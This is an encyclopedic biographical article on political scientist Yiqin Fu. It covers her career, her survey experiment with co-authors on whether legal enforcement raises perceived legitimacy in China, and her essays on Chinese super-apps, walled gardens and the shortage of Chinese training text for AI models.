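# Yiqin Fu: Political Scientist and Commentator on Chinese AI

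## Education, research posts and fields of study

Yiqin Fu (pronounced "ee-ching") is a political scientist who writes in English and Chinese about technology, China and artificial intelligence. According to her Carnegie Endowment staff profile, she has written for The Atlantic, Foreign Policy, Bloomberg and the Financial Times, and has been quoted in The Economist and MIT Technology Review. Her academic work is less visible, and much of it is about subjects other than China.

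Most public information about her career comes from that profile and a shorter biography on her personal website. Neither gives dates for her degrees or posts, so the order of events has to be inferred from their wording.

### Oxford, Yale and Stanford

Fu writes that she grew up in China and spent many of her formative years in the United States and Britain. She earned a BA in philosophy, politics and economics at the University of Oxford. Her next job, in both New Haven and Beijing, was as a research associate with the Paul Tsai China Center, part of Yale Law School.

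The center works on Chinese law and on relations between the United States and China. Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow there and a longtime contributing editor at the translation site China Law Translate, discussed the regulation of Chinese AI in The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing Is Controlling China’s AI Industry* (2025). Moritz Rudolf, another fellow, studies what China's rise means for the international legal order, according to China Observers' *Moritz Rudolf*. Neither of Fu's biographies describes her projects at Yale or attributes any publication to her time there. Her article in The Journal of Legal Studies, about law and political legitimacy in China, is close to the center's subject matter, but that alone doesn't establish that she began it at Yale.

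After Yale, Fu went to Stanford University for a Ph.D. in political science. The Carnegie Endowment also describes her as a J.D. candidate at Stanford Law School. On her own website, she mentions only the doctorate, but the newest post she lists there dates from 2023, so the biography may predate her legal studies.

Her doctoral research is on the political economy of innovation, the study of how political institutions and economic incentives shape the development and spread of technology. Much of the field starts from the problem that firms, left to themselves, tend to do less research than would be good for society. A firm that pays for research rarely keeps all of the benefit, because competitors copy the result or learn from it. Governments try to close the gap with patents, grants, tax credits and public purchasing. Politics determines which of these they choose and which firms benefit.

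Politics also affects what happens to a technology after it is invented. Established companies and workers that a new technology can hurt have reason to lobby against it, and their success depends partly on their access to legislators and regulators. This is one reason two countries with similar engineers and capital may adopt the same technology at quite different speeds. China is an obvious case to study because its government intervenes heavily in industry, but the same questions arise about American subsidies or European regulation. Fu gives her broader interests as innovation, U.S.-China relations, and comparative political and electoral systems.

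Carnegie lists statistical methodology as her secondary concentration. Its methods are useful for studying innovation, where simple comparisons often mislead. If a government gives research grants to the most promising firms in an industry and those firms later produce more patents than their rivals, some of the difference may be due to the grants, but the firms might have produced more patents anyway. Researchers can address this problem by assigning a treatment at random, as in a survey experiment, or by finding circumstances close to random assignment, such as firms that narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. Fu writes that she codes in Python and R, and her blog includes data analyses of United Nations votes and Chinese college admissions. Neither biography gives her dissertation title, so it is unclear which technologies or countries her thesis covers, or how much it relies on these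 methods.

Fu could be confused with Yiqing Xu, her co-author on the Journal of Legal Studies article, because their names look alike in English and both have worked in political science at Stanford. Xu is an established scholar with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stanford lists his main research areas as causal inference (the statistical study of cause and effect) and comparative politics, and notes that his recent work also touches on the social impact of AI. His interests overlap with Fu's, so readers can't always tell their work apart by subject alone.

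It is also uncertain whether Fu is still a candidate for either Stanford degree. Carnegie's profile describes her as a visiting scholar and a candidate for both degrees, but this text appears under a notice that she has left the organization, so it must predate her departure. The profile's education entry lists only her Oxford BA, as one would expect if she had finished neither degree when Carnegie prepared it. She could have completed one or both since then.

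### Fellowships in AI governance

Fu moved toward AI policy through two research fellowships, one at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and one at an organization that Carnegie calls AI Futures.

GovAI is a nonprofit that studies how governments, companies and other institutions should manage advanced AI. It published its first research agenda in 2018, when few people worked on the subject full-time. Its interests overlap with Fu's doctoral field. The board of directors listed on its *Team* page includes Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University known for his work on Chinese AI and on how technologies spread through economies.

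Many people come to GovAI through its three-month seasonal fellowships. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, each fellow works with a supervisor and spends the first two weeks exploring the field before choosing a research proposal. The result might be a journal article, a white paper or a shorter piece such as an op-ed. GovAI also has research fellows on its staff. Carnegie's phrase "research fellowships" could describe either position, so it doesn't establish which one Fu held. GovAI no longer lists her among its staff or affiliates.

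"AI Futures" is harder to identify. It could be the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, though Carnegie does not make that connection. It could also be the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, which offered fellows eight weeks at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México in January and February 2024 to work on projects about the risks of advanced AI. The Latin American setting fits Fu's later description better, but identifying it as the fellowship is only a guess.

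According to Carnegie, she "studied open-source governance and led policy workshops for technical talent" during these fellowships. The workshops covered emerging technology policy and took place across Africa and Latin America. Carnegie does not make clear whether she did all of this at AI Futures or divided it between the two organizations. It also names no countries or partner institutions and gives no attendance figures, so there is little basis for judging the workshops' scale or what participants went on to do. The phrase "technical talent" suggests that she was introducing engineers and scientists to policy, rather than teaching officials about technology.

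Here, "open-source governance" most likely means deciding whether and how developers should release powerful AI models to the public. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture can run or modify the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a post from the AI policy think tank IAPS, introduces a paper on this question led by Elizabeth Seger, then at GovAI. The case for release is that outsiders can examine the model, research moves faster, and control over AI is less concentrated in a few companies. The main worry is misuse. A developer can cut off an abusive customer who uses a model on the company's servers, but it can't recall weights that have been downloaded, and whoever has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

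The debate had changed somewhat by mid-2024. In a paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that "pro-open" and "anti-open" were no longer accurate labels for the two camps, since both increasingly accepted open release as a lasting and beneficial part of AI development that also carried risks. The paper listed seven points of emerging agreement and seventeen open questions. Fu was not an author of either paper, and neither biography identifies a publication by her on open models, so her position on the issue is undocumented.

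### The Carnegie Endowment

Fu later joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank based in Washington, as a visiting scholar in its Technology and International Affairs Program. The program publishes on Chinese AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines how the China AI Safety and Development Association emerged and the pressures it faces at home and abroad.

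The Carnegie Endowment lists Fu as a former visiting scholar, without giving dates for the appointment. It describes her work there as the study of "U.S. AI policy and governance", with no mention of China. Her legal training would be useful for research on American policy, much of which depends on what federal agencies and states have the authority to do. Her profile includes no list of Carnegie publications that would show which questions she studied.

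## An experiment on law and political legitimacy in China

Fu's best-documented academic work is a survey experiment with Yiqing Xu and Taisu Zhang, a law professor at Yale. In *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?* (2025), they tested whether a government can gain public support simply by enforcing its laws accurately and consistently, even when those laws restrict people's freedom and put no limits on top leaders. Among the urban Chinese residents they surveyed, such enforcement increased support modestly. Explaining decisions to the people affected had about twice the effect.

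The article appeared in The Journal of Legal Studies in June 2025, four years after the survey. An earlier working paper with the same title (Fu, Xu and Zhang 2021) includes the full text of the fictional cases and more detailed statistics. The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how they divided the work. Fu was a doctoral candidate at Stanford at the time.

### Legality and its neighbors

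The authors use "legality" to mean the accurate and consistent enforcement of law against everyone it covers, including officials. They call it "pure" because it sets no standard for what the law should contain. A government that bans a certain kind of film and enforces the ban equally on every studio has as much legality, in this sense, as one that protects filmmakers just as consistently.

In slides titled *Does "Pure Legality" Produce Political Legitimacy?*, Fu, Xu and Zhang place pure legality, the faithful application of a country's laws, somewhere between rule by law and the rule of law. Under rule by law, a state governs the population through legal rules, but officials need to apply those rules accurately only as far as that helps them keep control. The rule of law demands more than legality because it generally requires law to limit the government's use of power. If a country's laws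 place no limits on its top leader, officials who apply them faithfully give the country legality but not the rule of law.

Procedural justice is about whether officials treat people with respect, answer their questions and give reasons. This is separate from whether they follow the law. A police officer can politely explain an order that has no legal basis, and a clerk can apply a statute correctly without explaining anything to the person at the counter.

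The study measures perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a government action or institution is rightful. A survey can't show whether that belief is correct. David Thacher similarly warns in *The Limits of Procedural Justice* that treating people fairly doesn't settle when the police should use force.

### Why scholars doubted legality, and why China made it matter

The idea that legality can legitimize a government goes back at least to the German sociologist Max Weber, who saw "rational-legal" authority as a major source of legitimacy in modern states. Many later theorists were skeptical, and some argued that law earns support only when it protects rights or restrains power. Robert Grafstein objected in 1981 that Weber's account reduced legitimacy to stable and effective power, which made it hard to tell real belief from submission.

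Research on American policing added an empirical challenge. The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Can Police Enhance Their Popular Legitimacy Through Their Conduct?* (2017) uses a study of young men in New York City to test whether encounters with the police changed how legitimate they thought the police were. Fu and her co-authors cite Tyler's work for the finding that the lawfulness of police conduct has a negligible effect on public opinion, while fair treatment matters a great deal. Meares, Tyler and Gardener (2015), in *Lawful or Fair?*, called constitutional standards alone "an impoverished way to judge the rightfulness of police action". Studies in Europe and Australia reached similar conclusions.

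Scholars of authoritarian government were more willing to connect law with legitimacy, but usually because law brings some other benefit. Citizens might welcome reliable law because it helps the economy, or because courts appear to restrain officials. Susan Whiting's *Authoritarian "Rule of Law" and Regime Legitimacy* (2016) used a panel survey in rural China and found that government legal campaigns increased support for the state. Fu and her co-authors accept this finding, but point out that villagers were learning about legal aid that could help them with workplace injuries or property disputes, and may have valued that help more than the law itself.

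For most of the period after Mao, this distinction mattered little in practice because legal reform and private rights tended to expand together. Around 2008 the leadership grew wary of the courts and pushed them toward informal mediation. It changed course again under Xi Jinping, and after 2014 the government raised pay and qualifications for judges, moved control of court budgets and staffing from local to provincial authorities, and gave courts more power to review government agencies' decisions. Local implementation was uneven, but the authors consider the campaign serious.

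Over the same years, the state tightened censorship, became less tolerant of labor activism and, in 2018, removed presidential term limits. None of the legal reforms constrained the central party leadership, though the leadership gave its power a legal form by writing the party's supremacy into the constitution. Zhang and Ginsburg argued in *China's Turn Toward Law* (2019) that presenting the leadership as a champion of legality against corrupt officials had become a major source of popular legitimacy. Slower economic growth made such a source more valuable, because rising incomes had long been the government's main claim to support. It was an open question whether legality could win public support without new rights or limits on power.

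### The design of the experiment

Real legal reforms are hard to study because they change many things at once. People might support them because they protect rights, limit the government's power, make officials more predictable or treat citizens with respect. People might also value lawful conduct in itself, and the authors wanted to isolate this last reason.

They wrote fictional cases in which a government reduces people's freedom and no court or other outside body restrains it. Respondents therefore had no new rights or limits on power to reward. To separate the remaining explanations, the authors varied four features of each case:

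- **Issuing rules:** the government adopts formal written rules instead of passing down a general instruction.
- **Publishing rules:** it shows the rules to the public instead of circulating them only among those who enforce them.
- **Training officials:** it teaches enforcers, including company staff who carry out censorship, what the rules require.
- **Explaining decisions:** enforcers give a reason when an affected person asks for one.

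Publishing, training and explaining vary independently, but only in versions where rules exist, so there are eight versions with rules and one without.

If people value legality because it makes the government predictable, publishing the rules should increase its legitimacy, especially when trained officials apply them. People who value consistent enforcement for its own sake should respond to officials' training even when the rules stay secret, as they often have in Chinese internet censorship.

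The authors preregistered the study on March 18, 2021, filing their hypotheses and design a few days before they began collecting data, which makes it harder to fit a theory to the results afterward. They recruited online 1,040 urban residents from 26 provinces. Each respondent read four cases about an unspecified "Country W", concerning street vendors, fireworks sales, online television series and forum posts. After each case, respondents rated the government's action on a four-step scale from "extremely unreasonable" (0) to "extremely reasonable" (3). At the end, they said how much they trusted Country W's government.

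Half the respondents saw a randomly chosen version of each case. The others saw one version throughout: 158 people read only cases without rules, 175 read cases with rules but no other feature, and 187 read cases with all four features. The authors used these fixed groups to measure how repeated exposure affected trust in the government as a whole. They also used them to check whether reading one case changed people's ratings of the next, and found no sign that it did.

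In the version of the television case without rules, Country W's media regulator tells streaming platforms about the "spirit" of a government meeting on cleaning up the internet. In the other versions, it issues a document with 20 standards for online series, which it either posts on government websites or sends only to the platforms. The platform's reviewers either attend the regulator's training sessions and then pass a national exam, or start work without training.

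The platform then removes *The Critical Point*, a popular series from South Korea. A disappointed viewer, Mr. Zhang, asks why. Either he gets no reply, or the platform tells him that the series broke a limit on screen time for "violent and vulgar" content.

Every version ends with the same statement that the platform removed 20 series that year, a tenth of its total, and that most users were satisfied with it. Otherwise, respondents who assumed that trained reviewers removed fewer shows might have rewarded lighter censorship instead of better enforcement. The forum case likewise fixes the share of deleted posts at 5 percent.

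### What respondents rewarded

Neither issuing rules nor publishing them had a statistically significant effect on ratings. Training raised perceived legitimacy by about 0.15 standard deviations, and explanation by about 0.3. The authors found no sign that any feature strengthened or weakened the effects of the others.

The results therefore supported two of the four preregistered hypotheses, that people view government action as more legitimate when officials have training and when officials explain their decisions. They cast doubt on the other two, that people reward the mere existence of formal rules and that they reward the predictability gained by publishing them.

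A standard deviation measures how much answers vary from one person to another. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating with training would be higher than about 56 percent of ratings without it, and the average rating with an explanation would be higher than about 62 percent of ratings without one. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The working paper reports an effect of 0.12 points on the rating scale for training and 0.23 for an explanation. A gain of 0.12 points is equivalent to 12 in every 100 people moving up one step on the scale while nobody else changes their answer.

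The authors convert the training effect into 3 to 4 percentage points of public support, which they say could turn a narrowly unpopular policy into a comfortably popular one. This conversion is loose, because a gain of 0.12 points, or 4 percent of the scale's range, doesn't mean that 4 percent of people changed sides. Someone who moves from "quite reasonable" to "extremely reasonable" raises the average as much as someone who moves from disapproval to approval.

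The effects also varied by case, again in points on the 0–3 scale:

| Case | Average rating in the control group | Added by training | Added by explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street vendors | 1.69 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Fireworks sales | 1.95 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Online television series | 1.96 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Forum posts | 1.97 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Training made no difference in the television case. The authors are not sure why, but suggest that respondents may not have believed anyone could censor media in a law-like way. The forum case counts against this explanation, since it also involves censorship and training had the largest effect there of the four cases. Some of the variation between cases may be due to chance.

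The control-group ratings complicate the claim that legality works even for unpopular policies. The authors chose the two censorship cases expecting them to be controversial, but respondents rated both close to "quite reasonable" and were less happy about the removal of street vendors. The wording may have made censorship easy to accept. In the forum case, many of the deleted posts are labeled with terms such as "false", "offensive" or "pornographic", and no version mentions criticism of the government. The result is better evidence about censorship that people largely tolerate than about the suppression of dissent.

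### Did people value legality itself?

The best evidence that they did is that training raised ratings by about 0.16 points even when the rules were secret and nobody explained the decision. If respondents had cared only about predictability, publishing the rules should have raised ratings too.

In their slides, Fu and colleagues consider three possible reasons why it didn't. Respondents might not have cared about predictability, or they might have thought they could work out the rules by watching enforcement. Fu and colleagues find both unlikely and think it more probable that respondents doubted their own ability to understand published rules. In that case, training wouldn't have made the government much more predictable either, since someone who can't understand a written rule is unlikely to deduce it from scattered decisions. The working paper concluded that predictability played no part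 in the training effect. The 2025 article claims only that predictability doesn't fully explain the effect, and the evidence supports this weaker claim better.

Training may have suggested competence or care, though, and respondents could have been reacting to those as much as to legality. In the fireworks case without training, officers never form a consistent understanding of the rules. In the forum case, moderators go without training because of time pressure. The UNC School of Government's *Procedural Justice in Policing* treats neutrality as part of fair decision-making. By that definition, the training effect belongs partly to procedural justice, because officers appear neutral when they apply legal principles consistently.

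The null result for issuing rules is also awkward. In the working paper, the hypotheses about issuing rules and training officials both had the label "Legality for its own sake", so one of the two tests failed. The article renames the first "Law's Desirability" and suggests that people may see little legality in formal rules until officials have the training to apply them. This interpretation is plausible and fits the authors' emphasis on enforcement, but they offered it after seeing the results.

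In the main survey, officials explained themselves only where rules existed, and they cited the rule that someone had broken, so respondents might have liked the reply because it mentioned a law. The authors therefore surveyed another 420 people and varied only whether officials issued rules and whether they explained themselves, so that some respondents read about officials who gave reasons without any formal rules. Explanation again added about 0.2 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, whether or not rules existed. Issuing rules again made no significant difference. The authors describe this extra survey as their only meaningful departure from the preregistered plan. The working paper gives the extra survey's size as both 248 and 420 respondents in the text and 294 in the tables, while the article uses 420 throughout.

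Repeated exposure also affected trust in the fictional government. People who saw all four features in every case rated their trust 0.7 points higher (about 0.4 standard deviations) than people who saw only unpublished rules. The working paper describes the scale as 0–10. Because the first group also saw training and explanation, the comparison can't show how much of the added trust came from legality.

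Jinwen Wu, a predoctoral fellow at Stanford, later reran the main analyses on the original data and got the same results. Wu had been a research assistant on the article and did the work under Xu's supervision. The rerun is a useful check on the calculations, but it is not independent evidence that new respondents would react the same way.

### From Country W to China

The authors conclude that the Chinese government's approach to legal reform is "politically well conceived". The survey supports this conclusion only if its respondents resemble the wider public and answered honestly, and if people react to real officials much as they do to fictional ones.

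The sample was not nationally representative, although the authors set quotas for age, gender, education and province. They argue that the effects probably extend beyond urban internet users because they were similar in almost all subgroups. But comparisons within an urban online sample are weak evidence about people outside it, and the effects varied more between subgroups than this argument suggests. Training added 0.17 points among people with below-median incomes but only 0.05 among those with higher incomes, too little to distinguish from zero. Explanation added 0.31 points among stronger supporters of China's political system and 0.14 among weaker ones. If the same pattern holds nationally, the government would gain less from explanation among weaker supporters, the people it most needs to win over.

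People may not answer political surveys honestly under an authoritarian government. Random assignment reduces this problem, because fear that raised everyone's ratings equally couldn't explain why people rated trained officials above untrained ones. Using an unnamed country may also have made respondents more candid, though Country W looks a lot like China. Its street vendors face *chengguan*, the urban management officers found in Chinese cities, and its officials enforce fireworks rules every Lunar New Year.

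The inference from fiction to real life is the weakest. Respondents learned from the story that officers had been trained and, in some cases, that the training had given them a clear understanding of the rules. Chinese citizens have to judge this from official publicity and their own dealings with the state, where enforcement may look much less consistent. Reading about someone losing a stall is also different from losing one's own. The authors suggest that real effects might be larger, because survey answers fell within a narrow range. The effects could also be smaller or fade quickly, and a survey taken immediately after reading can't settle this.

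Even if the results carry over, it is unclear why Beijing hasn't put more effort into explaining decisions, which earned twice the reward. The working paper suggests that explaining may be harder to do well. Consistent enforcement is fairly mechanical, but respect is hard to guarantee across a large bureaucracy, and a rude answer may be worse than no answer.

The authors doubt that pure legality has the same effect in the United States, and in their slides they lean toward the view that the result holds only in some countries. One possible reason is that Chinese elites of the late 19th and early 20th centuries saw law as necessary for becoming a modern nation, often without connecting it to civil liberties or limits on power. Iza Ding and Jeffrey Javed's *The Autocrat's Moral-Legal Dilemma* (2021) offers some evidence of a difference between the two countries. In their survey experiments,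 court rulings that conflicted with popular morality did not significantly reduce Chinese respondents' trust in the regime. But the American policing studies used different questions and situations, so the methods could explain some of the contrast. Giving the same cases to respondents in both countries would test this more directly.

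## Essays and commentary on the Chinese internet and AI

Fu's writing for the general public draws on public data, personal experience and reasoning about incentives. Her early blog posts answered narrow questions. By 2021 she was writing about how technology companies shape what people in China read and write. In 2023 The Economist used one of her points to help explain why Chinese AI developers trailed American ones.

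### From data posts to technology

Fu blogs in Chinese and reposts some of her posts in English, according to the biography on her website. One of the 2018 posts she lists there compares Chinese-English machine translation from Google, Microsoft Bing, Baidu, Tencent, Sogou and NetEase Youdao.

The same year, in *Who Votes with China, and Who Votes with the U.S. and Europe*, Fu (2018) measured how closely countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly matched. Since Beijing joined the UN in 1971, North Korea had voted most like China and the United States least like it. Europe voted as a bloc. Votes correlated at 0.7 or higher (out of a maximum of 1) in 68 percent of pairs of European countries, compared with less than 10 percent of pairs on other continents.

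Fu was surprised by how similar India's votes were to China's, since India is a rival of Pakistan, which is close to China. On UN General Assembly votes since the Cold War that the US State Department considered important, India ranked eleventh in similarity to China. This was partly because about 18 percent of Assembly votes concern the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, on which India has historically sided with the Palestinians. Countries can therefore vote alike while disagreeing about trade or borders, which the votes don't capture.

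Fu also pointed out a weakness in her method, which gave every vote the same weight. Political scientists had found that such measures make the United States and the Soviet Union look more alike during parts of the Cold War than afterward. She couldn't reproduce their alternative index from the published description, so she charted their figures alongside her own.

Within a month, Coogan (2018) reused one of her charts on the blog The Sounding Line to illustrate a China-led political order built on trade and investment. Her data can't support a claim that strong, because Assembly votes are largely symbolic, as she had warned, and a correlation between votes doesn't show why governments cast them.

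Fu began covering technology companies more regularly in 2021, when she published an interview with the head of Huawei's autonomous driving business and a post on the fashion retailer Shein. The two newest posts she lists are "The Hinton Intellectual Dynasty", probably about the family or students of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and "The Ever Changing Theories of China and AI", from 2023.

### What China lost by skipping the desktop

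In *The Unintended Consequences of China Leapfrogging to Mobile Internet* (May 2021), Fu argued that China had skipped the open web and that Chinese writing had suffered as a result. Commentators had often praised the country for going straight to mobile payments and other phone-based services.

She starts by dividing online writing into quick reactions to the news, which go stale within hours and suit social media timelines, and reflective pieces, which are meant to be read long after publication and suit blogs. Her translation comparison had about 30,000 views by May 2021, two-thirds of them from more than a year after publication. An article with steady readership over three years would have the same share, so the post's readership had barely declined. For the UN post, the share was about half.

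Old posts depend on search engines for new readers, and Fu thinks the order in which technologies arrived affected whether search engines could reach those posts. In the English-speaking world, people first got used to visiting web pages on desktop computers. They wanted a way to find those pages, and Google grew by indexing them. In China, a few super-apps, which combine messaging, publishing, payments and other services, became the main way into the internet. Their owners didn't need search engines to send them visitors, so they had little reason to let search engines index their content.

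Algorithmic timelines further reduced demand for search, because scrolling takes less effort than typing. Start-ups built only for phones, and older platforms made their desktop versions worse to push people into their apps. These changes created walled gardens, platforms whose content outside search engines cannot easily index or link to.

WeChat was her main example because she believed it held the vast majority of China's original writing. At the time, WeChat allowed no external links, Google and Baidu didn't index its posts, and she found its built-in search engine "practically useless". Readers who opened an article outside the app couldn't see the author's other posts.

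If an article effectively disappears after a day, its author has little reason to spend a week on it. Fu wrote that her Chinese social media posts reached 100,000 to 200,000 people a day, but she published the essay in English because future readers were more likely to find it. She wondered whether search gave the United States an advantage in creating and spreading knowledge. If so, she thought, it was a lucky legacy of the desktop era that neither American companies nor officials had planned.

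The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Two posts by one author show that English writing can stay in circulation for years, but not how much Chinese writing the closed apps prevented. Measuring that would require something like comparing the same authors before and after they moved to WeChat. Fu was also struck by how little substantive Chinese content she came across in 2021, but by her own argument, good Chinese articles would be hard to find even if people were writing plenty of them.

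### Why Fu doesn't mainly blame censorship

Fu expected some readers to blame censorship, but she argues that Chinese search engines would have remained weak even if China had relaxed its restrictions on speech. A new search company would still have needed access to the platforms' content, and the platforms would have resisted because they could make money from advertising without the search company. She also points to Google, which doesn't censor its results and which she considered the best search engine for Chinese content, but which still couldn't find articles on WeChat.

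The Google example is good evidence that companies can hide text without any help from censors, but weaker evidence about how the closed apps came to dominate. Google, perhaps the company with the most to gain from an open Chinese web, stopped running a search engine in mainland China in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking. Censorship can also discourage long-lasting work directly, since authors may not want to spend weeks on something a platform could delete. One platform censored the Chinese version of Fu's own UN post while it was gaining readers there.

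Fu asked what would encourage more reflective writing in Chinese, and suggested forcing platforms to allow indexing. That would make old articles easier to find, but it wouldn't make people who prefer scrolling look for them. She also asked whether the United States would have developed a search engine if it had gone straight to mobile.

Fu asked whether Google's dominance encourages blogging in other developing countries where most people own only a phone. This is the most promising of her questions because it could test the theory. China's internet is mobile-first, closed and censored, so China alone can't show which of these matters most. If Google's dominance does encourage blogging in those countries, closed apps explain China's problem better than phones do.

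### Email and strangers

In the second half of the essay, Fu applies the same history to work, arguing that email never became standard in Chinese workplaces because the country skipped the period when office workers would have adopted it. She had no data on this, but said she wouldn't be surprised if instant messaging made up 90 percent of work communication. Multinational companies still used email, though her readers on Chinese social media complained that emails often went unread.

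Fu thinks email has two advantages over chat. It keeps discussions of different subjects apart, which newer Chinese workplace software such as ByteDance's Lark and Alibaba's DingTalk can also do. It also lets people write to a stranger at another organization by guessing the address, and the workplace apps offer no equivalent. Fu writes that Chinese professionals can generally connect only after meeting in person and adding each other on a messaging app, and that Chinese has no word for "cold-emailing".

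Fu is concerned about the loss of weak ties, the connections between people who barely know each other. An entrepreneur might never reach a willing investor, or a student a mentor. She asked how anyone could test this idea or measure the value of relationships that never formed. Researchers could send the same inquiry to strangers by email and by messaging app and count the replies, but that would only measure who answers. People without email may also rely more on introductions and group chats, which would offset part of the loss.

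### Journalism and audience

Fu's articles for news organizations are harder to trace than her blog. Her biography says she writes for the Financial Times' Chinese edition, but it gives no titles or dates for her work there or elsewhere, so it is unclear whether any of these articles discuss AI. The Carnegie Endowment also does not give the subject or date of her comments in MIT Technology Review.

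Her audience is also uncertain. The figure of 100,000 to 200,000 people a day is her own estimate for Chinese social media in 2021, and she didn't name the platforms or explain how she counted. It doesn't cover her X account, @yiqinfu. The essay mentions her tweets, which she thought people read only at the moment she sent them, so she was posting on Twitter, as X was then called, by May 2021. Neither of her biographies mentions the account. No reliable follower count has turned up, nor have dated posts or citations that would show what she writes about there and who reads it.

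### From closed apps to a shortage of training text

The Economist's reference to Fu is easier to examine because Law in Action's *Why China Lags Behind in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces part of the article, "Model Socialists", from May 13, 2023. The Economist estimated that China was two or three years behind America in foundation models, the large general-purpose models used in systems such as ChatGPT. It blamed shortages of data, hardware and expertise.

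China once seemed to have plenty of data. Its government gave surveillance records to companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, which used them to build excellent facial recognition systems. But language models need a huge amount of ordinary text, and developers collect much of it from the web. The Economist cited figures from the research site W3Techs showing that 56 percent of websites were in English and only 1.5 percent in Chinese.

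The magazine then cited Fu as saying that people in China use the internet mainly through super-apps, and inferred that text inside these apps would be harder for AI developers to collect. It suggested that a lack of data might explain why Wu Dao 2.0, a 2021 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had made so little impression despite its size.

Fu's 2021 essay doesn't mention AI. She may have drawn the inference about training text elsewhere, as The Economist didn't say where she had made her point. The inference is reasonable because search companies and AI developers both use automated programs to collect web pages, so a platform that blocks one will often block the other.

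But The Economist used only part of her argument. It focused on text that exists inside apps, while Fu was at least as worried about text that nobody writes. No AI developer can train on articles that were never written, but Tencent, which owns WeChat, stores the app's articles and could in principle train models on them or license them to other companies, if the law and its agreements with users allowed it.

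The website figures are also a poor measure of the shortage because they count sites rather than words and largely miss writing inside apps. They matter less, too, because Chinese developers can train on text in other languages.

### What later Chinese models show

Opinion about China's data had already reversed once by the time The Economist's article appeared. That May, Roach (2023) recalled the optimism of Kai-Fu Lee, who expected in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that China would gain an advantage from applications that used large amounts of data. By 2023, data had become a reason to expect China to fall behind. The title of Fu's 2023 post, "The Ever Changing Theories of China and AI", suggests that she had noticed how often such explanations changed, though it doesn't show which she found convincing.

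The explanation soon had to change again, because in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which the Carnegie Endowment credited with placing Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier". Less than two years earlier, The Economist had put China two or three years behind. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, although they remained some months behind the best American systems.

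This is strong evidence that a shortage of Chinese text didn't stop Chinese companies from building excellent models. The shortage may still have had an effect, because a company can partly make up for less of one resource with more of another, and The Economist had also named hardware and expertise as obstacles. Some of the gap in 2023 may also have come from a late start. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* cites interviews in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he decided to hire language model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022.

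Developers most likely made up for the shortage with other text, much of it in English. Some early Chinese models had English training data, according to GovAI. The English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding.

Skills can also carry over between languages. ChinaTalk's *China's ChatGPT Fever* reproduces a February 2023 post by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI. He wrote that models had learned to follow instructions in other languages even though OpenAI had trained them to do so almost entirely in English, and that nobody knew why. But these models had already been trained on some Chinese text, so the result doesn't show that English can replace Chinese as a source of knowledge.

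Access to foreign text depended partly on the Chinese government. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, officials first drafted a regulation that would have required all sources of training data to comply with the state's information controls. That would have cut developers off from much of the wider internet and delayed new models by months. The final version, in July 2023, instead made companies responsible for what their systems produced.

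Censorship could therefore have caused its own data shortage, even if Fu was right that it wasn't the main reason for the lack of lasting Chinese writing. Roach saw a dilemma for China's leaders because language models benefit from the free flow of ideas. The South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown* put more weight on chips and the loss of researchers to the United States. The change to the regulation partly fits both views, since strict control of training data would have had significant drawbacks, and officials chose to avoid most of them.

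It is unclear how much better Chinese models would be with access to the closed apps. Developers disclose little about their training text, and the best-known benchmarks are a poor measure of the difference. R1 learned much of its reasoning skill by practicing on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where WeChat articles would help little. The articles could help more with questions about a local hospital or a dispute among Chinese engineers that took place entirely inside an app.

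Researchers could measure this by asking different models questions whose answers appear only on WeChat. If Tencent's models did much better than similar models from its rivals, that would suggest the walls keep useful text from other developers. The test wouldn't measure the loss that worried Fu in 2021, because no model can learn from articles that people decided weren't worth writing.
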